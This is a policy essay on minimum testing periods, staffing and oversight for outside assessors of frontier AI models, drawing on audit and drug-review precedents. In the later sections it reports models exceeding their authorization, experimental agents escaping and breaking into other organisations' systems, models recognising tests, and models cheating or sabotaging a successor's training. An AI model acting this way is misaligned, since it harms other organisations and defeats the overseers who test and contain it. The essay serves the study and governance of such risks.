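A rule that sets a minimum could lengthen testing periods, whereas reporting that they were too short does not. By late 2026 the European Union had put a figure in a code of practice, the United States had set a maximum for its own government's access, and several people had proposed waiting periods for models that developers use only internally.

### The figures in force

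The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes one way to meet them. Under its Appendix 3.4, developers must give evaluation teams enough time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests, depending on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as suitable for most of the risks and testing methods that the Code covers.

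That sentence begins with "For example", so the 20 days are an illustration, not a strict minimum. A developer that allowed eight days could argue that this was enough for a familiar test. The wording also leaves it unclear when the days begin. Because test design counts toward the total, a developer might include days the assessor spent planning before it could use the model.

The duty covers the developer's own test teams as well as outside assessors. It applies to the full risk assessment that a developer must complete before putting a model on the EU market, but not to lighter tests during development. A developer can do without outside assessors if the model is about as safe as an earlier model that the developer already considers safe, or if the developer searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer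 must allow for the missing evidence when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that the Commission's AI Office could enforce them one year later for new models and two years later for models already on the market.

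No penalty for a short testing period appears to have become public. Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released the month after enforcement began, but this does not prove a breach, since other teams may have had longer and the 20 days are only an example. The AI Office may know more than the public because, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers must send it a report before release that covers external evaluations. It may not have enough staff to check those reports. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and said that the office's employees "constantly have to meet urgent deadlines".

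AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, uses the same number more cautiously. According to the sentence miclchen quotes, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" to assess "substantially novel systems". This describes how long the work tends to take, and it doesn't cover minor updates. No regulator enforces AEF-1, but an assessor can cite it when asking a developer for more time.

The American figure is a maximum. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) reports that President Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" on 2 June 2026. The order gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", a phrase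 quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of the models' hacking ability.

The American framework's maximum of 30 calendar days contains 20 to 22 weekdays, which is about the EU Code's usual minimum. A single day of access would also satisfy "up to 30 days". The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The government and the developer choose these partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

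Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* argues that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that refuses risks its reputation and may attract national security scrutiny. The government also has stronger tools. According to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, it used export controls to delay Anthropic's Claude Fable. The number of days developers have given the government under the framework is not public.

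### Waiting before internal use

All these periods end with a release of some kind, but a developer's staff may use a model for months before that. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use can lead to misuse or to harm from a misaligned model, and that thieves might steal a powerful model even if the developer has only stored it. AI Futures Notes warns against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal use.

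In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) proposes a minimum testing period before a developer can use a model internally. The developer would file a hash of each checkpoint with an outside auditor. A hash is a short code computed from the model's exact weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Changing any weight would change the hash, so the developer could not secretly substitute another version. Until a fixed number of calendar days had passed, the developer could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. Legislators would start with 10 days and might raise the minimum to 90, because some problems of more capable models, such as those that appear over long tasks or in swarms of models, take longer to find.

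The developer could keep training the model during the wait. Wang considered blocking that too, but thought developers would respond by saving fewer checkpoints for testing. The rule would exempt weak models and cover a family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly treated a family as exempt would face a penalty. In an emergency, such as when a patched model was needed to counter a harmful one, the outside body could clear one named checkpoint for that incident only. A standards body or the legislature would then confirm or revoke the decision.

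Ten calendar days contain six to eight weekdays, which is about what many assessors already get. The wait would give assessors time only if the law also gave them access from the day of filing, because in Wang's scenario the developer files the hash and then does the testing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for a different reason, which is to keep AI models from speeding up the development of their successors too much. Anthropic will try 14 days as an experiment. In a passage quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the company commits to not using a new frontier model for research on future models' capabilities during the first 14 days after training. Staff could still use the model for other things, and the commitment does not require any testing.

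In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes that developers use only publicly released models for their internal research. This would close the gap between the public's models and the company's, but it would also give developers another reason to release quickly, which would increase the time pressure on assessors.

| Rule or proposal | Time | What has to wait | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
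| EU Code | At least 20 business days, as an example | Sale in the EU | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| US executive order | Up to 30 days | Release to other trusted partners | Voluntary |
| Wang | 10 calendar days, perhaps rising to 90 | Internal use beyond safety testing | Proposal |
| Amodei | 60 to 90 days | Use in research on more capable models | Proposal |
| Anthropic | 14 days | Use in research on more capable models | The company's own experiment |

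### A calendar with a replaced checkpoint

A developer that wants to release a model on Monday 1 March 2027 must give the assessor access by the morning of Monday 1 February to allow 20 business days of testing, ignoring public holidays. This leaves the developer no time to read the findings before it decides whether to release the model. If it wants a week for that, access must begin by Monday 25 January.

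On the morning of day 12, Tuesday 16 February, the developer replaces the checkpoint. The assessor has spent eleven business days on a version the developer will not release, and has nine left. The rule on minimum testing periods determines what happens next.

| What the clock does | Earliest release | Business days on the released version |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | Monday 1 March | 9 |
| Restarts | Tuesday 16 March | 20 |
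| Restarts only after a material change | 1 March or 16 March | 9 or 20 |
| Continues, but with at least 10 days on the final version | Tuesday 2 March | 10 |

If the testing period keeps running when a developer submits a new version of the model, the developer can follow the rule and still defeat its purpose. It could hand over a rough early version on day 1 and wait until day 19 to hand over the version it plans to release, leaving two days to test it.

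A full restart prevents this but discourages repairs. Suppose the assessor reports a serious flaw on day 10 and the developer fixes it by day 12. The fix delays the release by eleven business days, whereas releasing the flawed checkpoint causes no delay. Some developers would accept the delay. Others would add a filter instead of changing the model, or wait until the model was finished before giving anyone access, so that assessors' findings arrived too late to influence training.

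Restarting the testing period only after a material change avoids both problems if someone can tell which changes are material. The Code of Practice has no rule about restarting the period, but it comes closest to this option because developers need not repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. A regulator could also borrow the Code's test for whether a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model passes if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher on quick benchmarks (apart from small gains that do not materially raise the risk), and no known difference between the two would materially increase the risk.

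The quick benchmarks are the weak part, because they would probably reveal that a new checkpoint is better at hacking, but not that it has started to falsify data in one run out of 600. The developer also has an interest in the result. It would be safer to let the assessor decide, and to restart the minimum testing period only for the tests that the change could affect. For example, if the developer has retrained the model to refuse more requests, the assessor needs to repeat the red teaming but perhaps not the test of what the model knows about viruses.

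Wang's hashes would show whether the checkpoint changed but not how much, since a month of further training and a change to a single weight both produce a new hash. They also do not cover filters or instructions outside the weights. Her scheme gives each checkpoint its own waiting period, so filing a better version late does not restart the wait for the earlier one. With a 10-day wait, a checkpoint filed on 1 February could be used internally from 11 February, and its replacement, filed on 16 February, from 26 February. With a 90-day wait, the dates would be 2 May and 17 May, and the two waits would overlap.

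The last row of the table is a compromise with a shorter delay, only one day in this example. If the replacement arrived on day 19, the developer would wait until 11 March, compared with 25 March under a full restart. Late swaps would therefore cause long delays while early repairs caused almost none, which is roughly what a regulator should want. Ten days might still be too few if the new version behaved very differently.

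### What waiting costs

The obvious drawback of a minimum testing period is that people get useful models later. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the American 30-day window could delay businesses' access to new abilities. The actual delay is often shorter than the minimum. If a developer already needs two weeks after training for its own checks, a four-week minimum would delay release by only two more weeks, as long as the assessor works at the same time. If this happened with every model, customers would get each one two weeks later than they otherwise would, but the delay would not grow with each release.

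A wait before internal use can also slow the development of later models, because each model helps to build the next. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delay was limited because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the project's modelling to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that the uncertainty is high.

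People disagree about whether these delays are a drawback. Gould and Bostock wrote "only" in their title, Lifland wants a longer wait, and Häggström was almost speechless at how short 14 days is. They are judging the wait by how much it slows AI progress. For an assessor, what a team could find out in that time is more relevant, and 14 days with good access might be worth having even if they slowed AI progress very little.

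Delay can also do harm when a new model fixes a weakness in the current model's safeguards. If criminals are already exploiting the weakness, 20 more business days of testing give them more time to do so. Wang's emergency exception covers only one checkpoint and one incident, which makes it hard to abuse, and a rule on public releases could include the same exception. Delay is also a problem for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because defenders need it before attackers have something similar. Under the American arrangement, trusted partners could start using the model to fix their systems while assessors were still testing it for wider release.

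### Ways around a minimum

A developer might split one large release into several small ones. If a rule covered only models that score at least 5 points higher than their predecessor on some index, three updates of 2 points each would all escape it, even though the third model would be 6 points better than the last properly tested one. Wang's rule would cover the third update because it compares each checkpoint with the last model that completed its waiting period. Similarly, under the Code, a model that skipped the full assessment because of its similarity to another should not become the reference for the next model.

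Another risk is that the minimum becomes the norm. Developers that would have given assessors six weeks may give them 20 business days and describe that as full compliance. Drug approvals bunched just before the legal deadline, and releases could similarly bunch just after the legal minimum. Assessors would then still face the same kind of deadline, but a later one. However, long testing periods are rare, so a minimum of 20 business days would help many more assessors than it hurt.

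A minimum testing period should count only the days when the assessor can use the model at the agreed capacity. If it counts from the date of an email granting access, the minimum can be met even if the connection fails for the first week. The count should also pause when the developer takes several days to answer a question that holds up the work. The Code of Practice partly addresses these problems by requiring that assessors have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and help from engineers in fixing faults.

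Staff shortages are harder to account for in a minimum testing period. Four people can do 640 hours of work in 20 business days, but if three of them are needed by other developers, the fourth can do only 160. Under the Code, a developer may rely on an outside assessor's assurance that it has enough staff, and an assessor that wants the work is unlikely to say it doesn't.

A long minimum testing period could worsen the shortage of assessors. With about 260 weekdays in a year, a team that takes no holidays can assess 32 models if it spends eight weekdays on each, but only 13 if it spends 20. Unless assessors hire more people, more developers will be unable to find a qualified assessor who is free. The Code then lets them proceed without one, so some models could receive no outside assessment.

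### Fixed periods and scaled periods

A fixed testing period is easy to enforce because checking it requires only two dates. But it wastes time on minor updates and allows too little for the models that most need testing. The EU Code, AEF-1 and the access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose are all meant to adjust for a model's novelty.

Suppose a developer releases twelve models a year, of which nine are minor updates and three are large advances. Testing every model for 20 business days would take 240 days of an assessor's time. Testing each update for 5 days and each large advance for 40 would take 165 days, which saves 75 days while doubling the time spent on the large advances.

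This only works if someone sorts the models correctly before the testing that would reveal how novel each one is. At that point, the developer knows the most about the model but also has the most to gain from calling it a minor update. Charnock and colleagues also point out that "appropriate" in the Code may refer to best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and that the Code does not explain concretely what each requires. Disagreements between a developer and an assessor over these terms could therefore take longer to resolve than the testing itself.

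The best arrangement is probably a fixed default with limited exceptions. Assessors would get 20 business days of working access to every covered model. A developer that wanted a shorter period would have to explain in writing, before testing began, which earlier assessment still applied and why. If an assessor found on day 3 of a five-day period that a supposedly minor update had capabilities its predecessor lacked, it would be entitled to the remaining 17 of the full 20 days.

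## Staffing, budgets and checks on the assessors' own work

An assessor with too few people may not finish an assessment even with twenty business days of access. A minimum testing period therefore needs an agreed estimate of hours alongside it. Before access begins, the assessor would list the planned steps, the hours each should take and the people available, and the developer would sign the list. If the work needs more hours than those people have, both sides would find out in time to add people, cut a step openly or move the date.

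### What extra people can speed up

Some parts of an assessment are easy to divide. Software can run hundreds of attempts at once, and ten people can each read forty transcripts. Other steps must happen in order. Assessors must design a test before they can debug it, and finish debugging it before they can interpret the score. Extra people help little with these steps because they first have to learn how the test works.

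Suppose that 60 of an assessment's 400 hours form a chain of design, debugging and interpretation, with 20 hours for each and one person working at a time. Any number of people can share the other 340 hours. With N people, the assessment takes

hours from start to finish = 60 + 340 / N

| People | Weeks needed | Weeks needed if the design is ready before access |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
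| 20 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Ten people can supply 400 hours of work in a week, but they would need more than two weeks to finish this assessment because some steps must wait for others. Real teams can save time by designing one test while another runs, but a new model checkpoint or a software fault can cause delays.

Reserve staff are most useful for work that people can share, such as rereading transcripts after a rerun. They should sign the non-disclosure agreement and get their accounts before testing starts, or they will spend their first days on paperwork. An assessor with ten staff who keeps two in reserve has to pay for 80 hours a week that no contract covers. When those two aren't needed, they could design tests for future models, which would also leave fewer tasks that must be done in sequence during an assessment.

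An assessor also needs a limit on simultaneous jobs. A simple rule would let a person work on two overlapping assessments only if the agreed hours for both fit into her week. The drawback is that the assessor has to turn some developers away, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. It also describes developers bringing in outsiders to help with their own testing in busy periods, so developers may be competing with assessors for the same specialists.

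### Guaranteed use of the model

Staff can't do much while they wait for access to the model. Suppose an assessor plans five attempts at each of 60 hacking tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt, or 15 billion tokens in total. The tokens would cost little compared with the staff's wages, but if the connection allows 2 billion tokens a day and another tester uses half of them, the attempts will take 15 days.

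A higher daily token cap may not be enough. If each attempt takes about a day, finishing in five days means running 60 at once. The access agreement should therefore guarantee the assessor a reserved number of tokens per day and of simultaneous attempts, with a margin for reruns. With a 50% margin, this assessor would need 4.5 billion tokens a day and 90 simultaneous attempts.

### South Korea's standard audit hours

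South Korea has tried to regulate auditors' hours directly. After an accounting scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering in 2015, it introduced standard audit hours as part of a wider reform that took effect for the 2019 financial year. The country's institute of accountants calculates a figure for each company from its size, industry and complexity. Asia Economy's *Increase in Audit Hours and Fees, Quality Improvement* explains that if an auditor's hours fall far short of the standard, the authorities may assign the company a different auditor.

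Kim and Jeong (2022), in *The effect of application of standard audit hour on audit quality*, compared listed companies in 2018 and 2019. Like López and Peters, they treated large abnormal accruals, which may reflect managers' adjustments to profit, as a sign of poor auditing. After adjusting for differences between companies, they found that these accruals fell by about 1.1 percent of company assets, from a typical level of nearly 8 percent.

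The study has no control group, and the largest companies also began having their internal controls audited in 2019. Accruals improved on average, but they worsened at slightly more companies (984) than they improved (952). To test whether extra hours explained the improvement, Kim and Jeong kept only the companies that had improved. Among these, hours rose by an average of 14 percent, and larger increases went with larger improvements. This is weak evidence, because the dropped companies might have had large increases too.

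Within the same selected group, extra hours were associated with a larger improvement where auditors had shifted more of their time to quarterly and half-year reviews, outside the busy season. Having senior staff work a larger share of the hours made no detectable difference.

The Korean Accounting Association evaluated the whole reform for the financial regulator. According to Asia Economy's *[Dimmed Accounting Reform] ①*, average audit hours rose by 38.4 percent between 2017 and 2021, from 1,553 to 2,149, while fees rose by 84.1 percent. The association found no clear improvement in audit quality. Companies accused auditors of overcharging. Standard hours do not fully explain the higher fees, because the reform also made many companies accept an auditor chosen by the government, which left them less able to bargain.

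Minimum hours can also encourage auditors who do more than the minimum to cut back. From 2011 to 2014, the institute published average hours as guidance, with no penalties. Shin and Jeong (2017), cited by Kim and Jeong, found that auditors who exceeded the average cut their hours year after year. More hours were associated with lower accruals at companies whose audit hours were below the average, but not significantly at those above it. Extra time may therefore help most when an audit has too little time.

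The current standard may be too low to affect many large audits. *표준감사시간 산출모형의 적정성 검토* (최, 조 and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the institute calculates the hours, found that auditors generally exceed the standard at listed companies and fall short of it at unlisted ones. Average hours at listed companies fell from 2,458 in 2022 to 2,348 in 2025, according to Asia Economy's *Companies with Shorter Audit Input Hours to Be Prioritized for Inspection*. The regulator now plans to prioritize inspections of firms whose hours fall below the standard or below their own total for the previous year. The comparison with the previous year can identify a firm that cuts its hours but stays above the standard.

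There are no published hours for AI assessments from which to calculate a standard, and the work varies with each model. Estimating the hours for each job and comparing the estimate afterwards with the hours worked would suit AI assessments better than a fixed minimum. A large shortfall should prompt questions rather than an automatic penalty. If an assessor had to spend 400 hours on work that needed 300, it could pad the total with easy test runs. Professor Jeong Do-jin made a related objection to the Korean system, arguing that guaranteed hours remove the incentive to compete on quality.

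### Fees that pay for reviewers

The US Food and Drug Administration paid for more reviewers by charging the companies whose drugs it reviews. The agency's white paper, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, reports that its drug-review staff grew from 1,277 in 1992, when Congress authorised the fees, to 2,503 in 2004. That year, fees covered about half the cost of reviewing new drugs.

Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. Reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff, and the amount of funding seemed to matter much more than its source. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003), federal money had paid for rapid staff growth for about five years before drug companies began paying user fees. Mark Fendrick, one of the study's senior authors, suggested hiring more people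 to speed up reviews and funding them in other ways if companies' influence was a concern.

These results measure the speed of reviews, not their rigour. The fees came with review deadlines, and drugs approved just before those deadlines later had more safety problems. GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the programme had increased reviewers' workload, contributed to staff leaving and reduced training.

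Developers of frontier models could pay a set fee into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the assessors and pay them from it. The fee should pay for more assessors but shouldn't come with a promise of faster results. Assessors would no longer depend on the developer for income, though they would still need its cooperation to get access. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to explore such alternatives urgently.

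A fund like this would probably raise costs. In South Korea, fees charged by government-assigned auditors rose by about 45 percent in 2020. But if each company can bargain for a low price, auditors may spend too little time on the work. *낮은 감사보수는 감사투입시간의 감소를 가져오는가?*, a study of 5,517 yearly observations of Korean companies, found that unusually low fees were associated with audit hours below the standard. The largest audit firms cut their hours less than others did.

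### Publishing workloads

In November 2024, the PCAOB adopted a rule that would have made many American audit firms publish figures on their staffing. The figures would have covered eight areas, including workload, staff experience and turnover, partner and manager involvement, and how firms allocated audit hours (PCAOB, 2024). If the SEC had approved the rule, its earliest requirements would have applied from October 2027.

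The PCAOB withdrew the rule on 11 February 2025, before the SEC had decided on it. WICPA's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules on firm and engagement metrics* (2025) reports that the accountants' professional institute had warned that the rule could drive small and medium-sized firms out of auditing listed companies. The metrics are listed again in PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, but only as a research project, so nobody can say whether publishing them would have improved audits.

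The objection about small firms is stronger for AI assessors, because many of them are small. They could still publish a few figures they already need for planning: hours worked on each assessment, the most jobs any person had at once, and how many experienced staff left that year. A developer choosing an assessor, or a reader comparing two reports, could then see which team was overstretched. But low hours can also mean the team was efficient, so readers would also need the list of dropped steps.

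### A reader who can hold the report back

An audit of a listed company needs approval from a second partner who did not work on it. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, this reviewer examines the team's most important judgements and the supporting papers. The reviewer may come from another firm but cannot have led either of the two previous audits. A reviewer who knows that the team lacks sufficient evidence cannot approve the report. The client may not use the report without the reviewer's approval.

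*Engagement Quality Review*, a later study by PCAOB staff, reports some evidence of better audits since the rule took effect, with reviewers getting involved earlier and adding very few hours to the total. The staff cautioned that this did not establish that the rule had caused the improvement.

Second reviewers also miss a lot. According to the PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023), 42 percent of inspected firms had at least one deficiency in these reviews in 2022, up from 37 percent in 2020. Of the inspectors' critical comments, 82 percent involved a reviewer's failure to spot weaknesses that inspectors later found. One firm faced enforcement action in 2023 partly because it had not made sure that partners' workloads left them able to do the reviews properly.

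A senior person from outside the team should review an AI assessment, or one from another organisation if the assessor is small. The reviewer would compare the report with the original plan, check the logs to confirm that steps marked as complete were done, and read a sample of transcripts. The schedule must leave time for this review and for the team to respond. A reviewer who gets the draft the night before the findings are due can do little more than correct the wording.

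Her power to hold back a report could backfire, because a developer might release the model while she waits for the team to repeat a test. The team should therefore be free to tell the developer about a serious danger immediately, as long as it marks the finding as preliminary. She should withhold approval only from the full report and any reassuring conclusion.

### Time records that match the work

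If assessors work unpaid hours and leave them off their timesheets, the next estimate of hours based on those records will be too low, as happens in auditing.

Time records can be wrong even when a regulatory system depends on them, as happened in South Korea. Ji, in *Haphazard Audit Hours... Quality Control Remains a 'Challenge'*, reports that inspectors criticised all 13 audit firms named in a 2021 review for managing their hours badly. At one firm, people entered hours and supervisors approved them before the work began.

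AI assessors could record their hours daily, including unpaid ones, and let an outside inspector compare the records with test logs. A timesheet with 30 hours of debugging would look odd if the logs had no failed or repeated runs that week. The comparison works less well for thinking and reading, which leave few traces. Managers should avoid judging staff by overruns, because people who expect to be penalized for them will underreport their hours.

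### What AI tools save

AI tools could ease the staff shortage, particularly by doing the first reading of transcripts. For example, METR used an AI monitor to screen 385 attempts for cheating, which left 27 for staff to check.

Suppose a team has 400 transcripts and each takes ten minutes to read. If an AI reader flags 40, and people read those and a random 60 of the rest, they spend 17 hours instead of 67. But if ten transcripts contain cheating and the AI reader catches eight, the random sample has only a 31 percent chance of including at least one of the two the AI reader missed. The AI reader may also make the same mistake in every similar transcript, whereas several human readers would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

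In auditing, South Korea's institute has allowed lower standard hours since 2025 where digital audit technology makes the work more efficient, according to Asia Economy's *To Companies Excelling in Governance and Utilizing Digital Audit Technology*. But Herald Business (2026) reports that large audit firms told the regulator at a meeting in June that checking AI's work takes considerable staff and time. They could not yet say whether the savings would make up for falling fees and the cost of developing the tools. The firms were complaining about low fees, so they had a reason to play down the savings, and they gave no measurements that would show whether the savings were large enough.

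Assessors should therefore count the hours they spend checking a tool before they cut the hours in a plan. Automating work that isn't the bottleneck also saves little total time. In the 400-hour example, a tool that halved the 340 shared hours would cut a team of ten from 2.4 weeks to 1.9, because the 60-hour chain would remain.

### Who checks the assessors

Someone has to enforce all these rules. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This body could discipline assessors, for instance by revoking their accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. They also propose certificates at several levels, with endorsements for specialties, so that an organisation qualified to assess hacking risks would not automatically qualify to assess biological ones. Organisations that lack some of the skills needed could work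 together or subcontract.

Such a body could inspect a random tenth of assessments and compare the plan, timesheets and logs with the final report. If each inspection took 40 hours, this would add an average of four hours per assessment, or 1 percent of a 400-hour job. An assessor who skipped a 40-hour step would have a one-in-ten chance of being inspected. If inspectors always noticed the omission, and losing accreditation was equivalent to losing 2,000 hours of work, the expected loss from skipping the step would be 200 hours.

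The inspectors would have to come from the same small group of experts as the assessors, at least at first, and some would have to judge former colleagues. They would also need to see developers' confidential information, so non-disclosure agreements would have to allow inspection from the start. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and assessors, but strict ones would shrink the supply of qualified people further.

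*US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (Bloomberg Law, May 2026) reported that the PCAOB's new leaders had dropped nearly all the pending rule projects they inherited. An overseer of AI assessors modeled on the PCAOB could change course just as quickly if it depended on government approval.

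## Making release wait, and assessing during development

Assessors run short of time because developers usually set a release date first and fit the testing in before it. Developers could instead wait for the findings before setting a date. They could also let assessors start months earlier, while the model is still in training, so that less work remains as the date approaches.

### Setting the date after the findings

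If release is conditional on an assessment, the developer announces no launch date until the findings arrive. A public date is a commitment, like the early earnings announcements that made auditors less willing to recommend corrections. A developer that has promised customers a model on 1 March will find it hard to act on a serious finding that arrives on 25 February.

The developer would also answer each finding in writing, saying whether it has fixed the problem, disputes it or accepts the risk. If it claims a fix, it should give the assessor the repaired version to test. OpenAI said it had fixed the jailbreak that the AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.5, but the institute could not properly check the fix.

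*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This delay is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it could also let a developer release a model while a damaging finding is still secret. The written answers should therefore be complete before release, even if the public sees them later.

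Someone also needs the authority to delay a release. If that person or committee is named, outsiders know whom to ask when a serious finding changes nothing. At OpenAI, this could be the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board, which the company said in 2024 could delay a release over safety concerns. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit assessor will send this committee the unredacted findings of its current study at OpenAI, so the committee will have evidence that the public lacks.

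A fixed waiting period guarantees the assessor a set number of days, while a condition that release depends on the assessor's findings makes the developer wait however long they take. Such a condition on AI releases probably needs a time limit, as drug reviews did. For example, if the assessor has not delivered findings after 60 business days of full access, the developer could release the model but would have to publish a list of the unfinished work.

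A developer can still override a release condition it set for itself. It can make this harder by publishing the condition in advance, naming who may waive it, and promising to publish the reasons for any waiver. These steps wouldn't stop a determined company, but they would make its decision visible, which is useful if customers or legislators care.

### Releasing in stages

A developer that does not want to wait for every answer can release the model to a small group first. Wider use also reveals rare behaviour that a short round of tests would probably miss.

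Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 run in 1,000, and the developer gives it to 200 organisations that each use it 50 times a day. Over those 10,000 daily uses, the model would misbehave about ten times. If users notice and report only one case in twenty, the developer should get about five reports in ten days, and the chance of getting none is under 1 percent.

The drawback is that about a hundred real cases of misbehaviour occur in those ten days. That may be acceptable if the misbehaviour is a wrong data label that someone can correct, but not if it is an attack on another company's computers. The developer also learns little about deliberate misuse from a trusted group, since trusted users don't usually try to build weapons. And staging does not work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot take it back.

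Moving from one stage to the next also has to depend on findings. If the developer gives the model to partners on 1 March and has already announced a public launch for 15 March, assessors have the same deadline problem two weeks later.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The company explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). In other words, it did things users had not asked for or allowed.

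OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is evidence that a developer's internal test findings can stop a launch. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes the tests as OpenAI's own. OpenAI also set the standard and judged whether the model had met it. The decision is therefore weaker evidence that an outside finding would stop a launch, especially one that OpenAI's staff disputed.

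The circumstances were also unusual, because OpenAI was under heavy criticism after its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its authority would have been hard to defend. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the cancellation delayed OpenAI's next release by only weeks. A developer with a strong rival and no recent scandal might decide differently.

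### Laws and bills on outside audits

A legal condition on release would be harder to override than a voluntary one. The European Union comes closest to having one, because it requires a risk assessment before a model goes on sale there. But the developer still decides whether the risk is acceptable, so an unfavourable outside finding does not by itself block the release.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how involved outside evaluators were in their risk assessments, but does not require them to use any.

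The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports it. Requiring developers to let evaluators in does not by itself require them to wait for the evaluators' conclusions before release. Rubio-Licht argues that evaluations will be largely symbolic unless developers must fix or withhold models that fail.

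Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar point to Rubio-Licht. She wants measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix deficiencies and a clear division of responsibility. Without these, she warned, evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise".

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Such a body could have the power to delay a release, which no single assessor has, but its members would include the companies whose releases it might delay.

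### Why the final version can be too late

Even a binding condition on release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, because the escaped agents were running on models that were still experimental. An assessor who waited for a near-final checkpoint would have begun work after the breach.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called the hacks accidents. According to *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), a summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review, he traced the known escapes to one cluster of activity in May and June, which involved the same few models and flawed testing procedures that OpenAI has since dropped. He said the company now monitors all its training runs, not only released models. But on the day of the interview, OpenAI disclosed another escape, the first since it took preventive measures.

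Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the breach to argue for assessment during development. It gives three reasons why testing only the final checkpoint is not enough:

- A model can do serious harm inside the company, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor, long before anyone releases it.
- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.
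- Models increasingly recognise tests.

Apollo Research found less misbehaviour in Google's Gemini 4 Argon than in earlier models, but Argon's output referred to being tested so often that Apollo had less confidence in the result. Records of what a model did in training and internal use could help, since they include situations that no assessor staged.

However, the breach is weaker evidence for early assessment than it seems. OpenAI's own staff had full access to the models and the test environment and did not prevent it. An assessor would have helped only by checking how OpenAI contained its tests, noticing the flaw and persuading someone to act. A team studying whether models lie could have had early access and still missed the flaw. Early access gives assessors a chance to catch such problems, but the scope of their work and their influence matter just as much.

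### The September pledges and the White House Accord

Within weeks of the breach, developers were promising this kind of access. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" to check safety practices and commitments. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar promise on 12 September.

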